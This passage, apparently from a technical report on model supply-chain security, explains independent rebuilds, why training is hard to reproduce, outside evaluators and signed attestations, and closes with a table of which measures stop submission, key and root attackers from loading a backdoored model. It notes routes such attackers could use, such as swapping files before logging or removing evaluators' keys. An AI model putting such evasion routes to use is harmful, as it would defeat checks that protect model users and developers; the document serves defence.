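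A log helps after someone has signed a bad model. To stop the model from loading at all, verifiers can demand approval from a party that the attacker does not control. *CHAINIAC* (2017), by Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, is a design of this kind for software updates:

1. A threshold of the project's developers sign the release.
2. Independent servers check those signatures, and some of them also rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the developers' version.
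3. If the release passes, the servers jointly sign it and add it to a public chain of releases.
4. Users' computers accept only releases with this joint signature.

An attacker who holds the signing key cannot get a backdoored program through this process unless the published source code produces it, and anyone can inspect that code. The process would also have caught the SolarWinds attackers if outsiders had been able to build Orion from the clean source. SLSA recommends independent rebuilders for the same reason, and adds that users who download directly from a rebuilder avoid the original build system.

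For quantized models, re-deriving the weights can serve as the rebuild. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. In a training run on thousands of GPUs, the order can depend on the hardware, the software version and which chip finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a tiny difference early on can change nearly every weight by the end.

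Rebuilding a large model is also expensive. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training the 70-billion-parameter example model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 4.4 million hours, which would cost almost $9 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The rebuilder would also need the developer's training data. A small fine-tuning run on one machine, with fixed random seeds and settings that force the same order of operations, is more realistic to rebuild.

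Cryptographic proofs of training could one day replace the rebuild, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that no such system has yet been shown to work at the scale of large models. If the check allowed small differences between the two runs, it could miss a small targeted edit, as statistical tests can.

An outside evaluator can approve a model without repeating its training, much as an auditor can approve measurements for remote attestation. The evaluator could compare the release's digest with the training system's log, confirm the release with the developer's staff, run tests, and then sign the digest with its own key. If serving machines require both signatures, a stolen developer key is not enough to make them load a replacement model. A submission attacker would have to swap the files before the first log entry or corrupt the information the evaluator relies on.

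SLSA has a format for such approvals, the verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier checks many records and signs a single conclusion. This saves each customer from repeating the checks, but the verifier's key needs the same protection as the developer's.

### The measures against the last three attackers

The table applies only if serving machines enforce each measure. A root attacker who can change what those machines accept can usually remove that enforcement too.

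| Measure | Submission attacker | Key attacker | Root attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | No effect | Cannot copy the key, but can sign while access lasts | No effect |
| Threshold signing | Stopped only if signers check the files independently | Needs several keys, or one account that reaches them all | Harder if changes to the trusted keys also need several signatures |
| Keyless signing | No effect | Has no long-term key to steal, but can capture an account, workflow or provider | No effect |
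| Transparency log with a monitor | Exposed only if someone has an earlier record of the right digest | Exposed when someone spots the unexpected signature | Can make machines trust a different log |
| Witnesses | No effect | Cannot easily hide a logged signature, even with the log operator's help | Can replace the list of witnesses |
| Independent rebuilders | Stopped if the swap came after a repeatable build | Stopped if the build is repeatable and its inputs are clean | Can remove the rebuilders' keys |
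| Outside evaluators | Stopped if they compare the digest with training records, or happen to find the backdoor | Stopped if they confirm each release with the developer's staff | Can remove the evaluators' keys |
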